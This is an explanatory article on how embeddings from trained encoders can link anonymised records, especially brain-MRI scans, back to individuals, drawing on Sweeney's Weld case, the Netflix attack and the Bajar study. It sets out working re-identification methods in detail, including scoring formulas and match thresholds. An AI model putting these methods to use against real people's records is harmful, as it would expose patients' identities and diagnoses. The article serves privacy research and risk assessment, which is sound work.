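# Re-identifying people from learned features: how embeddings link anonymised records to individuals

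## What it means to identify someone from a feature vector

An encoder is a trained machine-learning model that turns a record, such as a brain scan, a voice recording or a page of text, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding, a feature vector or a representation. The embedding of a brain scan usually reduces millions of measured points to between a few hundred and a few thousand numbers. Training adjusts the encoder until records that resemble each other in ways that help with some task get similar embeddings, without anyone deciding in advance what each number should stand for.

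Embeddings are small and reusable. A researcher with ten thousand of them, each paired with a diagnosis, can train a diagnostic model on a laptop without receiving any scans. They also look harmless, since a row of decimals shows no name or face, and hospitals and companies often share them on the understanding that they identify nobody. Whether that is true depends on what data other people hold and on what "identify" means.

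### Comparing two embeddings

Most ways of identifying someone from an embedding begin by measuring how close it lies to another one. A common measure is cosine similarity. Picture each embedding as an arrow from a common starting point; the cosine similarity of *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

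Cosine similarity runs from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction. Suppose an attacker has an unnamed embedding with only three numbers, *a* = (1, 2, 2), and two embeddings whose owners are known, *b* = (2, 3, 6) and *c* = (6, 2, −3). The dot product of *a* and *b* is 1×2 + 2×3 + 2×6 = 20, and their lengths are √9 = 3 and √49 = 7, so their similarity is 20/(3×7), or about 0.95. The dot product of *a* and *c* is 6 + 4 − 6 = 4, and *c* also has length 7, so their similarity is 4/21, or about 0.19, which makes the owner of *b* a much better candidate than the owner of *c*.

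The attacker needs two scans of the same person to score higher than scans of two different people. A score of 0.95 alone does not show that two scans come from the same person, because some encoders place all brain scans close together, and two strangers may then score 0.95 as well. The attacker can also use a different measure of closeness if it separates people better.

### A hospital, a clinic and a patient

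Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 brain scans through a publicly available encoder and releases the embeddings for research. Each row holds an embedding, a diagnosis and the year of the scan, but no name. A private clinic in the same city has scans of its own patients, some of whom have also been patients at the hospital. One of them, Ruth, had a scan at the hospital in 2021 and another at the clinic in 2024. Somebody at the clinic downloads the encoder, runs the clinic's scans through it and compares the resulting embeddings with the hospital's, without seeing the hospital's scans. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same arrangement in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*.

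The hospital has removed the names, so its records are now what the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calls "de-identified" data. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), she uses the term for data whose holder has removed, generalised or replaced the names, addresses and telephone numbers, and she warns that people commonly mistake such data for anonymous data.

The hospital might instead pseudonymise the data. It would give Ruth's row a code, say P-4471, and keep a separate table linking codes to names, so that it could add her later scans to the same row or call her back if a researcher noticed a tumour. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses the word in this sense. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) summarises the definition, nobody can attribute the data to a particular person without extra information, which the holder keeps separate and protects.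 Pseudonymised data are still personal data in law, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that issues guidance on the GDPR, confirmed when it announced new guidelines (EDPB, 2025).

Data is anonymised only if nobody can realistically trace it back to the person, whatever was done to it. Under the draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the likelihood of tracing it must be insignificant but need not be zero. Even if the hospital destroyed its table of codes, Ruth's row might still fail that test, because the clinic never needed the table to identify her.

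### Six kinds of disclosure

People use "identify" for several different achievements, which call for different means and teach the attacker different things.

| Disclosure | What the attacker needs besides the released rows | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Nothing, if a row is unique | That this row belongs to one person and no other |
| Linkage | Another scan of the same person, and the encoder | That two records have the same owner |
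| Re-identification | Another scan of the same person with a name attached, and the encoder | Whose row it is, and so the diagnosis in it |
| Attribute inference | Embeddings of other people, with the fact in question attached | A withheld fact, such as sex |
| Membership inference | Access to a trained model and a record of the person; no released row | Whether that record helped to train the model |
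| Inversion | The encoder, and usually a stock of scans to practise on | An approximate copy of the original scan |

A person can be **singled out** without being named. In the EDPB's example, a street camera shows many people in black suits and many people with dogs, but only one person in a black suit with a dog, so that description singles them out. Nearly every row in the hospital's release is unique in this way, because two scans almost never produce the same several hundred numbers. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can act on it. An advertising network that recognises a browser by its settings can show the browser's owner different prices without knowing who they are, but a unique row in a hospital file gives nobody a way to reach the patient. If a patient has never had a scan anywhere else, their row can be singled out but not linked, because there is nothing to link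 it to.

**Linkage** and **re-identification** use the same computation. Suppose the clinic had sold its scans, without names, to a data broker, who finds that the hospital's row P-4471 and the clinic's scan 88 came from the same person. The broker has linked the two records but has not identified her, although it now has a longer history of her and more facts with which to look for her. At the clinic, scan 88 has Ruth's name on it, so the same comparison puts her name on the hospital's row. The clinic already had a scan of her, so it gains little from the embedding itself, but it learns her 2021 diagnosis.

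**Attribute inference** can work even on people the attacker has no other record of. The clinic trains a predictor on the embeddings of its own patients, whose sex it knows, and applies it to the hospital's rows. How well this works is a poor guide to how well linkage works. On a collection of scans from 150 people, Bajar and colleagues could link only 13.9% of scans to another scan of the same person with an encoder called SAM-Med3D, yet they predicted sex with 86.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With another encoder, AnatCL, they could link 92.1% of scans but predicted sex with only 67.7% accuracy. A hospital that checked only for linkage would therefore choose SAM-Med3D, the encoder whose embeddings make sex easier to predict.

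**Membership inference** means working out from a model whether a person's record was used to train it. Models often fit the records they trained on more closely than new ones. If the hospital had trained its own encoder on patients of its epilepsy unit and published only the encoder, somebody with a scan of Ruth who could detect that closer fit would learn that she attended the unit. Linkage would be impossible, because the hospital would have released no row of hers. (Some writers use the term for any dataset. In an example from the EDPB, somebody works out that Alex's data went into a dataset about members of a rowing club, and so that Alex is a member.) For embeddings, the more important case is linkage without membership. None of the encoders that Bajar and colleagues tested had trained on the scans in question, so a perfect membership test would have been negative for every patient,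 but linkage still worked. Keeping patients' scans out of the training data therefore doesn't stop the clinic from linking their records.

**Inversion** reconstructs a scan from its embedding. The attacker runs other people's scans through the encoder and trains a second model to predict each scan from its embedding. Inversion can succeed even when re-identification fails, because the attacker cannot tell whose brain a blurred reconstruction shows without comparing it with a named scan. Inverting a text embedding can identify someone directly, because the reconstructed sentence may contain the person's name. Linkage does not depend on inversion, since an embedding can be far too coarse to reconstruct a scan from and still be distinctive enough to tell one patient from ten thousand others.

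### Sweeney and the quasi-identifier

The clinic's attack is a new version of an old one. In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts, which buys health insurance for state employees, held a file on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred facts for each medical visit. Believing the file was anonymous, the commission gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars. The list had names and addresses, and both files had postal code, birth date and sex, so anyone with both could join them on those three columns. William Weld, the governor, lived in Cambridge and was in the insurance file. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postal code.

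Sex, postal code and date of birth were enough to single out most voters on the list because there were far more possible combinations than voters. Two sexes, five postal codes and the days of a hundred years make 2 × 5 × 36,500 = 365,000 combinations, and the list had 54,805 voters. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the same three facts made 87% of the US population unique.

That famous percentage is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the count and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not establish why the earlier figure was higher, but suspected that the 1990 data by postal code gave ages only in five-year bands. The lower figures are preferable because Golle's method is public and others can check it. Uniqueness also depends heavily on the precision of the birth date. With only the year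 of birth instead of the full date, the unique share in 2000 falls from 63% to 0.2%.

Sweeney calls such a combination a quasi-identifier, a term she credits to the statistician Tore Dalenius. Many people now also use the term for each single fact in the combination. Earlier writers had used the idea without evidence of how identifying any particular combination was. Sweeney measured this and carried out the match.

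The voter list alone could not make Sweeney's match to Weld certain. The epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2012) points out in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the list covered only about 55% of the people in Cambridge. Another man with Weld's birth date might have lived in the same postal code without registering to vote. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged fifty there. Each of the other 173 has a 364/365 chance of having a different birthday from Weld, so the chance that none of them shares it is (364/365)¹⁷³, or about 62%. This figure understates the strength of the match, since the voter list had already ruled out the registered men. If about 35% of adults were missing from the list, as Barth-Jones estimates, some 60 men remain in question and the same calculation gives roughly 85%. On his account, the match became certain because Weld had collapsed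 in public on 18 May 1996 and the papers had reported his hospital stay and diagnosis.

In *SoK*, a 2023 survey of ninety-four attacks on datasets, Powar and Beresford accept much of this criticism but conclude that an attacker who already knows the target is in the released file does not need a complete register of the population. If only one row in the file matches, it must be the target's. The clinic is in the same position if Ruth has mentioned her hospital scan.

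In a later test, Sweeney's team took 1,130 volunteers in a public genome project, 579 of whom had given their postal code, birth date and sex, and looked them up in voter rolls and other public records. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that the team named 241 of the 579, or 42%, and that the project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as correct. For these volunteers, at least, gaps in the public records seem to have prevented many identifications but caused few wrong ones.

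Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity, which blurs the quasi-identifiers until every combination in the file occurs at least *k* times. This prevents anyone from matching a person to a single row, but it doesn't prevent every disclosure. In Sweeney's example, with *k* = 2, two rows describe Black women born in 1965 whose postal codes begin with 0213, and both rows list hypertension. Someone who knows that such a woman is in the table can't tell which row is hers, but still learns her diagnosis.

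The remedy also assumes, as Sweeney states openly, that the data holder can tell which columns outsiders might also have. That is reasonable for a table of birth dates and diagnoses, but it does not hold in the same way for embeddings. Anyone with another scan of Ruth and a copy of the encoder can compute a value for every column, so the whole vector can be used to link records, as postal code, birth date and sex were in Cambridge. Unlike birth dates, two scans of one head always differ a little, so the clinic has to look for the nearest row instead of an equal one. An approximate match can be enough, since researchers had already matched Netflix users to public film reviews using ratings and dates that agreed only roughly.

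## Why many features together single a person out

A film rating that thousands of people share can still help to identify someone, because it rules out everyone who does not share it. Information theory measures this narrowing in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one person from *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. That is 13.3 bits for the hospital's 10,000 rows, about 14.6 for a file of 24,587 patients and about 33 for the world's population. A fact that is true of a fraction *p* of people gives −log₂ *p* bits, so sex gives about 1 bit and a birthday without the year gives about 8.5.

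Bits add up only if the facts are independent. Somebody who knows that a patient is over eighty learns little more from hearing that she has retired. Even with independent facts, log₂ *N* bits is only a minimum. If 10,000 people fall at random into 10,000 equally common combinations of facts, only about 37% have a combination to themselves. Ten more bits give about a thousand times as many combinations, and 99.9% of people are then alone in theirs.

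The idea that several unremarkable facts can together identify a person goes back at least to 1959, according to Narayanan and Shmatikov's *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (2019). Early work, up to and including Sweeney's, applied it to demographic facts because databases held little else. Narayanan and Shmatikov had applied it to films.

### The Netflix attack

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each rating had a date, but the subscribers had no names. Picking one of them takes about 19 bits. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, supposed that an attacker knows a few films somebody has rated, roughly how they rated them and roughly when. The attacker first gives every record *r* in the file a score:

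$$\text{score}(r)=\sum_i \frac{1}{\log n_i}\left(e^{-|\rho_i-\rho'_i|/1.5}+e^{-|t_i-t'_i|/30}\right)$$

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. For film *i*, *nᵢ* is the number of subscribers who rated it, *ρᵢ* and *tᵢ* are the rating and date the attacker has, and *ρ′ᵢ* and *t′ᵢ* are the corresponding values in the record. (The paper prints the exponents without the minus and absolute-value signs, but the method doesn't work without them.) An error of thirty days cuts the date's contribution to 37% of its full value instead of ruling the record out.

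The factor 1/log *nᵢ* gives rare films more weight. A film with 100 raters counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The difference in information is larger, about 12.2 bits against 2.3, so the weighting is a rule of thumb that favours rare films fairly mildly.

Next, the attacker subtracts the second-best score from the best and divides the result by the standard deviation of all the scores. If this normalised gap is below 1.5, the attacker abstains. Suppose the best score is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.4. If the second-best score is 1.8, the gap is 3 and the attacker accepts the match, but if it is 2.7, the gap is 0.75 and the attacker abstains.

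The algorithm needs to be able to report no match because Netflix had released the records of only about one subscriber in eight. For anyone else, even the best-scoring record belongs to someone else. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the algorithm again, it usually reported correctly that the target was missing.

The algorithm singled out 99% of records using eight film ratings and their dates, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough to single out 68%. Without any dates, the algorithm still singled out 84% if the attacker was right about six of eight films outside the 500 most popular.

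A few films are enough to single someone out because people's viewing histories overlap so little. Suppose no stranger's record agrees with the target's on more than a share *s* of the target's films. The chance that a given stranger agrees on *m* films picked at random is then at most about *sᵐ*, so among *N* people the expected number of such strangers is at most about *N* × *sᵐ*. Bringing this bound below 0.01 among 480,189 people takes 26 films if *s* is one half and eight if *s* is one tenth. Most subscribers in the Netflix file had no close neighbour, even when Narayanan and Shmatikov ignored ratings and dates and compared only which films people had seen. Datta, Sharma and Sinha later proved theorems about when a variant of the algorithm works, in *Provable De-anonymization of Large Datasets with Sparse Dimensions*.

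The success rates come from simulations, in which the attacker's knowledge was a piece of the Netflix record with errors added. The test with real outside data used only a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a public film site, because the researchers wanted to respect the site's terms. They found two matches, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations. They could not confirm either match, although gaps that large are hard to explain by chance. They warned that the sample was too small to show what share of IMDb users an attacker would find.

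An attacker whose knowledge is less exact gets fewer bits of identifying information from each film. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on pools of 1,000 Netflix users, with dates off by up to 21 days and about half the ratings off by one star. The original method still found over 98% of targets from eight ratings, but only 56% to 60% from two, depending on its settings. An AI agent running GPT-5 found 79.2% from the same two ratings, while one running Claude 4.5 found 53.3%. A better matching method can evidently identify more people from the same facts, though some of the difference may come from how readily each method declines to name a match.

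Conversations about films are vague, but people become easier to identify as they mention more films. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match people's posts in Reddit's main film forum with their posts in smaller ones, among 9,781 candidates. When they set the threshold so that 90% of the proposed matches were right, they found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

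### Four places and times

Movements identify people in much the same way. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) analysed fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four points, each giving an hour and the area of a phone antenna, were enough to single out 95% of them. Picking one person from 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits, so each point supplied roughly five. Blurring the data gave little protection because uniqueness fell only as about the tenth root of the resolution, so records ten times coarser would keep nearly 80% of it. The study did not name any of the people it singled out.

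The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam objected that such figures depend on small datasets, and estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of some 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the same method on their own records in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*. Starting from 200,000 people, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the real share was about 70%. The method assumes that everyone who is not unique has exactly one perfect double, which gives the lowest possible estimate. Their own model estimates by extrapolation that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people, though they could prove only that the share is at least 22%.

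### Adding up weak features

Every row of an embedding has a value in every column, so having a value in one column doesn't set a person apart the way a rare film does. Ruth's two scans also differ slightly in every column. A simple model shows how such inexact features can still identify her when combined.

In a simple model, each person has a true value for each of *d* independent features, and these values follow a bell curve with variance 1 across people. Each scan measures every feature with a random error, also of variance 1. Each feature is a poor identifier on its own, because the error in a single scan is typically as large as the variation between people.

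Two scans of Ruth differ only by their errors. The squared difference in one feature therefore averages 1 + 1 = 2, and the squared distance over all the features averages 2*d*. Scans of two different people also differ in their true values, so the average for one feature is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the total is 4*d*. The squared distance between different people varies around 4*d* with a standard deviation of √(32*d*). Measured in those standard deviations, the gap between the two averages is

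$$\frac{4d-2d}{\sqrt{32d}}\approx 0.35\sqrt{d}$$

The difference between the averages, divided by the spread, is 1.1 for ten features, 3.5 for a hundred and 7.9 for five hundred. This ratio rises because the difference grows in proportion to the number of features, *d*, while the spread grows only with the square root of *d*, since chance differences in separate features partly cancel out.

Ten such features would be nearly useless for finding Ruth in the hospital's file. About 1,090 of 10,000 strangers would have rows closer to her clinic scan than her own row is expected to be. With a hundred features, the expected number of such strangers falls to 0.07.

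Friedman, Djanian and colleagues (2020), in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, observed the same effect in police photographs of 13,004 people. As they added features, the similarity scores between strangers became less spread out, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in errors. The number of features needed to keep rank-1 accuracy steady grew with the logarithm of the number of people, as one would expect from the count of bits.

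Greater stability helps more than additional features. A common measure of stability is the intraclass correlation, the share of a feature's total variance that comes from lasting differences between people. In the model, this correlation is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If it is *r*, the gap becomes *r*√(*d*/2), so halving *r* means the attacker needs four times as many features. A hundred features with *r* = 0.5 separate people as well as 2,500 features with *r* = 0.1. Friedman and colleagues found values between 0.8 and 0.9 for all 128 features of FaceNet, a face-recognition encoder from Google, but they had kept only the two most similar photographs of each person, which probably raised the values.

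In the same model, measuring a feature a second time gives −½ log₂(1 − *r*²) bits of information about who the person is, or 0.21 bits when *r* is 0.5. A hundred features this poor give about 21 bits, which is enough in principle to pick one person out of the hospital's file. Picking one person out of the world's population would take at least 160 of them.

### Longer vectors are not always riskier

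An embedding of 2,048 numbers is not necessarily more dangerous than one of 512. The calculation assumed independent features, but the numbers in real embeddings are correlated. If each of ten features is copied fifty times, the vector has 500 numbers, and the expected squared distances are 1,000 and 2,000, just as for 500 independent features. But the standard deviation also grows fiftyfold, so the gap is still 1.1 standard deviations, the same as for the original ten features.

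One way to account for such redundancy is to estimate the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of quantities needed to describe the variation in the embeddings. The surface of a globe sits in three-dimensional space, for example, but latitude and longitude specify any position on it. Researchers can estimate the dimension from the distances between embeddings, because the number of neighbouring points within a small radius grows with the square of the radius on a surface and with its sixteenth power in a sixteen-dimensional space.

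In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated an intrinsic dimensionality of about 16 for SphereFace, a face encoder that produces 512 numbers. For FaceNet they got about 12, whether the encoder produced 128 numbers or 512. Friedman and colleagues needed about 60 components to account for all the variance in FaceNet's 128 features, but they used principal component analysis, which counts only straight directions. It needs three components for the surface of a globe, even though latitude and longitude are enough to locate any point on it.

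An embedding with a low intrinsic dimension can still single a person out. If each of sixteen numbers has eight reliably distinguishable levels, together they carry 48 bits, more than enough to give everyone in the world a different code. Gong and colleagues trained a network to compress SphereFace embeddings from 512 numbers to 16. They set the threshold to accept one in a thousand pairs showing different people. On a set of mostly frontal photographs, the share of pairs of the same person that were recognised fell from 96.7% to 96.0%. On a harder set, it fell from 71.3% to 59.8%. Shortening embeddings might therefore do very little to protect a hospital's patients.

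The brain encoders that Bajar and colleagues tested show how poor a guide length is. These are their results on the collection of 150 people:

| Encoder | Numbers per scan | Training images | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-Med3D | 384 | Medical, many organs | 13.9% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 512 | Brain MRI | 66.5% |
| AnatCL | 512 | Brain MRI | 92.1% |
| DINO-ViT | 768 | Ordinary pictures | 82.4% |
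| Brain-MRI-SSL | 2,048 | Brain MRI | 57.6% |

The longest embedding ranks fourth out of five. DINO-ViT, which was never trained on medical images, did better, and so did a set of fifteen anatomical measurements. The encoders differ in design, training and scan preparation as well as length, so the table cannot isolate the effect of any one of these, but it is enough to rule out length as a measure of risk.

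### What makes a feature stable

To help link records, a feature must differ between people and stay the same for each person. Sex is very stable but provides only one bit of information. The tilt of the head in the scanner varies widely, but also between scans of the same person. Brain shape is more useful to an attacker because it differs from person to person and usually changes slowly. Some of the patients in the table had scans several years apart, and the anatomical descriptors used to guide AnatCL's training identified people nearly as well as its full embedding did.

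All five encoders did better on a second collection, where the scans were between two weeks and two years apart. Even SAM-Med3D reached 77.5%. The shorter intervals may explain part of this, but the second collection also had fewer people and more scans per person, which makes matching easier.

Preparing the scans can make features more stable by removing differences that have nothing to do with the person. AnatCL's software warps each scan to fit a standard brain and keeps a map of the grey matter. The software for 3D-Neuro-SimCLR removes the skull and applies a simpler alignment, and SAM-Med3D uses no preparation specific to brains. AnatCL has the highest rank-1 accuracy of the three in the table, followed by 3D-Neuro-SimCLR and then SAM-Med3D. Bajar and colleagues suggest that preparation contributed to the differences, though their comparison cannot prove it. If they are right, the steps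 hospitals take to make scans comparable for research also make a patient's scans easier to link.

A change of scanner can make it harder for the attacker to link scans. If a feature partly reflects the make of the machine, it makes Ruth's two scans look less alike when the hospital and the clinic use different makes, and it makes strangers scanned on the same machine look more alike. These effects do not always prevent a match. Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, reliably linked scans of the same people across datasets after removing the skull. They used standard preparation and compared the images directly, without training any model to recognise people.

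## Matching two vectors of the same person

To link Ruth to row P-4471, the clinic first has to repeat everything the hospital did to her scan, not just run the same encoder. DINO-ViT, for example, accepts two-dimensional images, not three-dimensional scans, so Bajar and colleagues took ten slices in each of three directions from the middle half of every scan, encoded all thirty and averaged the results. A clinic that chose other slices would get a somewhat different embedding even from an identical scan.

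The clinic then compares its embeddings with the hospital's. If it has one scan from each of 2,000 patients, there are 2,000 × 10,000 = 20 million pairs to score, which is a small job for a laptop. Cosine similarity would do, but Bajar and colleagues used a score built on the Canberra distance, which divides each difference by the size of the numbers involved:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_k \frac{|a_k-b_k|}{|a_k|+|b_k|}}$$

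For the three-number embeddings used earlier, *a* = (1, 2, 2) and *b* = (2, 3, 6), the terms of the sum are 1/3, 1/5 and 4/8, so the score is 1/2.03, or 0.49. For *a* and *c* = (6, 2, −3), the terms are 5/7, 0 and 5/5, and the score is 0.37. The owner of *b* is again the better candidate. No single position in the vector can add more than 1 to the sum, so a few very large numbers cannot determine the result.

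For each hospital row, the clinic ranks its own scans by score and must decide whether to accept the top one as a match. The attacker in the brain study always accepts it, which is reasonable because every scan in that test has at least one partner from the same person. The clinic can't safely do the same. If each of the hospital's 10,000 rows belongs to a different patient, at least 8,000 of them belong to people the clinic has never scanned, and each of those rows still has a most similar scan. The clinic therefore needs a minimum score, or a minimum gap between the best and second-best candidates like the one in the Netflix attack.

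### Rank-1 accuracy and linkability

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of released records whose most similar reference record belongs to the same person. In symbols,

$$\text{rank-1 accuracy}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q}\mathbf{1}\{u_i=u_{j(i)}\}$$

where *Q* is the set of scans tested, *uᵢ* is the person in scan *i*, and *j*(*i*) is the reference scan most similar to scan *i*. The bold 1 stands for one if the two people are the same and zero if they are not. Bajar and colleagues treated each scan in a collection in turn as the released one and used all the others as the reference collection.

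This measure counts a match as successful if any one of a person's other scans ranks first, so someone with five other scans in the collection gives the attacker five chances. It also averages over scans, so people with many scans count more often as well as being easier to find.

Linkability measures how well similarity scores separate pairs of scans of the same person from pairs of scans of two different people. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2023) devised this measure in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* for the disguised records that biometric systems store in place of a fingerprint or iris scan. An international standard requires that nobody be able to link such records across databases, but there had been no general way to measure how far a system fell short.

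The calculation starts from pairs whose owners are known. For any similarity score *s*, these pairs give an estimate of the probability that a pair with that score comes from one person, and of the probability that it comes from two. Subtracting the probability of two people from the probability of one gives the strength of the link, with negative results set to zero. Linkability is the average strength over all same-person pairs:

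$$D(s)=\max\bigl(0,\;P(\text{same}\mid s)-P(\text{different}\mid s)\bigr)$$

$$D=\int p(s\mid \text{same})\,D(s)\,ds$$

It is 0 if the two sets of scores overlap completely and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Maouche, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Study of Speech Anonymization Metrics*, write the strength of a link in a form that is easier to compute:

$$D(s)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{2\,\omega\,\lambda(s)}{1+\omega\,\lambda(s)}-1\right)$$

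Here *λ*(*s*) is how many times as common the score *s* is among same-person pairs as among pairs of strangers, and *ω* is the expected number of same-person pairs for every pair of strangers. Suppose 80% of same-person pairs and 2% of stranger pairs score high, and lower scores are no more common among same-person pairs than among stranger pairs. Then *λ* is 40 for a high score. If both kinds of pair are equally common, *ω* is 1. The strength for a high score is then 80/41 − 1 = 0.95, and linkability is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

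Bajar and colleagues acknowledge that linkability depends on the choice of *ω*. With a hundred pairs of strangers for every same-person pair, a high score would more often come from strangers than from one person, and linkability would drop to zero even though no scan had changed. It is therefore safer to use linkability to rank encoders than to read it as a probability of being identified. It is also practical, because a hospital with repeat scans of its own patients can compute it before releasing anything.

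Linkability also assumes an attacker who makes perfect use of the scores, whereas most attackers would accept every pair that scores above some threshold. Maouche and colleagues simulated a case in which the difference matters. Software gives each recording of one speaker one of two artificial voices at random, and gives a second speaker a voice between those two. Two recordings of the first speaker are then either very similar or very dissimilar, and recordings of different speakers fall in between. Linkability was 0.99, while a measure that assumes a threshold gave 0.81 on a scale where 1 means complete privacy. The two measures agreed well in 72 tests on real speech, so the distinction seems to matter mainly for deliberately altered data.

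### Five encoders and two collections of brain scans

Bajar and colleagues ran the attack on two public collections of scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. OASIS-2, mentioned earlier, covers 150 people with two to five scans each, taken at least a year apart. MIRIAD covers 69 people with up to twelve scans each, mostly between two weeks and two years apart. The researchers dropped 185 of MIRIAD's 708 scans because they repeated another scan from the same session. They used all five encoders as published, without further training.

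| Features | Rank-1, OASIS-2 | Rank-1, MIRIAD | Rank-1, MIRIAD with 2–5 scans each | Linkability, OASIS-2 | Linkability, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5% | 97.1% | 91.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6% | 97.3% | 93.6% | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9% | 77.5% | 59.1% | 0.26 | 0.51 |
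| Fifteen measurements | 75.0% | 99.9% | not tested | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Random guessing would identify the right person about 0.7% of the time on OASIS-2 and 1.4% on MIRIAD, so even SAM-Med3D's 13.9% is about twenty times chance.

To test how much MIRIAD's extra scans helped the attacker, the researchers randomly kept between two and five scans per person and averaged the results of ten such runs. AnatCL's match rate barely fell, but SAM-Med3D's dropped by 18 percentage points to 59%, still far above its 13.9% on OASIS-2. MIRIAD's smaller number of people can explain only part of that difference. If the right scan outranks a randomly drawn stranger with probability *q*, it outranks 149 strangers with probability *q*¹⁴⁹ and 68 strangers with probability *q*⁶⁸. A rate of 13.9% among 150 people therefore becomes 0.139^(68/149), or about 41%, among 69, and less if *q* varies from scan to scan. Something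 else must explain the remaining gap between 41% and 59%, and the shorter intervals between MIRIAD's scans are an obvious candidate.

With fewer scans, SAM-Med3D's linkability fell only from 0.511 to 0.508. Linkability is an average over all pairs, so removing some at random should change it little, whereas rank-1 accuracy depends on whether one very similar scan remains. The two measures can also rank features differently. On OASIS-2, the fifteen measurements have higher linkability than DINO-ViT but lower rank-1 accuracy.

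Those fifteen measurements come from FreeSurfer, a program that measures brain anatomy. They beat three of the five encoders on OASIS-2 and all five on MIRIAD. A hospital that released a short table of anatomical measurements instead of embeddings would therefore gain little privacy, at least with measurements as distinctive as these. An earlier study by three of the same researchers re-identified 66% to 73% of people from brain features, even after software had removed the faces from their scans.

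### Predicting sex from the same embeddings

Bajar and colleagues predicted sex with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and tested it only on people whose scans were not used to train it. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for women and for men.

Brain-MRI-SSL predicted sex best, at 90.9% on OASIS-2 and 95.5% on MIRIAD, but ranked fourth of the five encoders for linkage on OASIS-2. AnatCL predicted sex worst on both collections, at only 69.5% on MIRIAD. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that warping every brain to a standard shape removes differences in overall size, and men's brains are larger on average.

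Rui Santos and others argue in a commentary on medical encoders that predicting somebody's sex does not identify them, and that linking records takes deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data. AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* summarises their case. Predicting a fact about someone and identifying them are indeed separate risks, but the same method would work for any withheld fact that the embeddings reflect and for which the attacker has labelled examples, and some of those facts would matter more to Ruth than her sex.

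### Encoders that nobody trained to recognise people

The embeddings still distinguish people, as the table shows, even though none of the five encoders learned from names or patient numbers. Therefore, either training keeps more than the tasks require, or some of the tasks require telling people apart, or both.

At least some of the training tasks probably required telling people apart. 3D-Neuro-SimCLR and Brain-MRI-SSL use contrastive learning, which makes two altered copies of each scan and trains the encoder to pull their embeddings together and push the embeddings of other scans away. Most of those other scans presumably show other people, so an encoder does well by finding what distinguishes one brain from another. The method can also hinder an attacker, because when two scans of the same patient are in one batch, training pushes them apart like any others. AnatCL's training draws together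 scans of people with similar anatomy and similar ages, so anatomy is part of its task.

Linkage doesn't require contrastive learning, however. DINO-ViT learned by making one network's output match another's for a different view of the same picture, without pushing the vectors of different pictures apart. SAM-Med3D learned to outline organs. Bajar and colleagues suggest that this different purpose may explain why its vectors were the hardest to link, but their comparison isn't enough to tell.

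An encoder can keep information that its task doesn't require, because training rewards it for keeping useful information but usually doesn't penalise it for keeping the rest. *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification* (Tian, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes a test on 6,569 chest X-rays from 1,000 patients. An encoder trained only to classify ordinary pictures achieved a rank-1 accuracy of 39.9%, where guessing would succeed about once in a thousand tries. TransReID, an encoder trained to recognise people in photographs, reached 33.9%, and Align, trained on pictures and their captions, reached 0.9%. None of these encoders had been trained to recognise patients, so a hospital cannot tell from the lack of such training how well an encoder can re-identify them.

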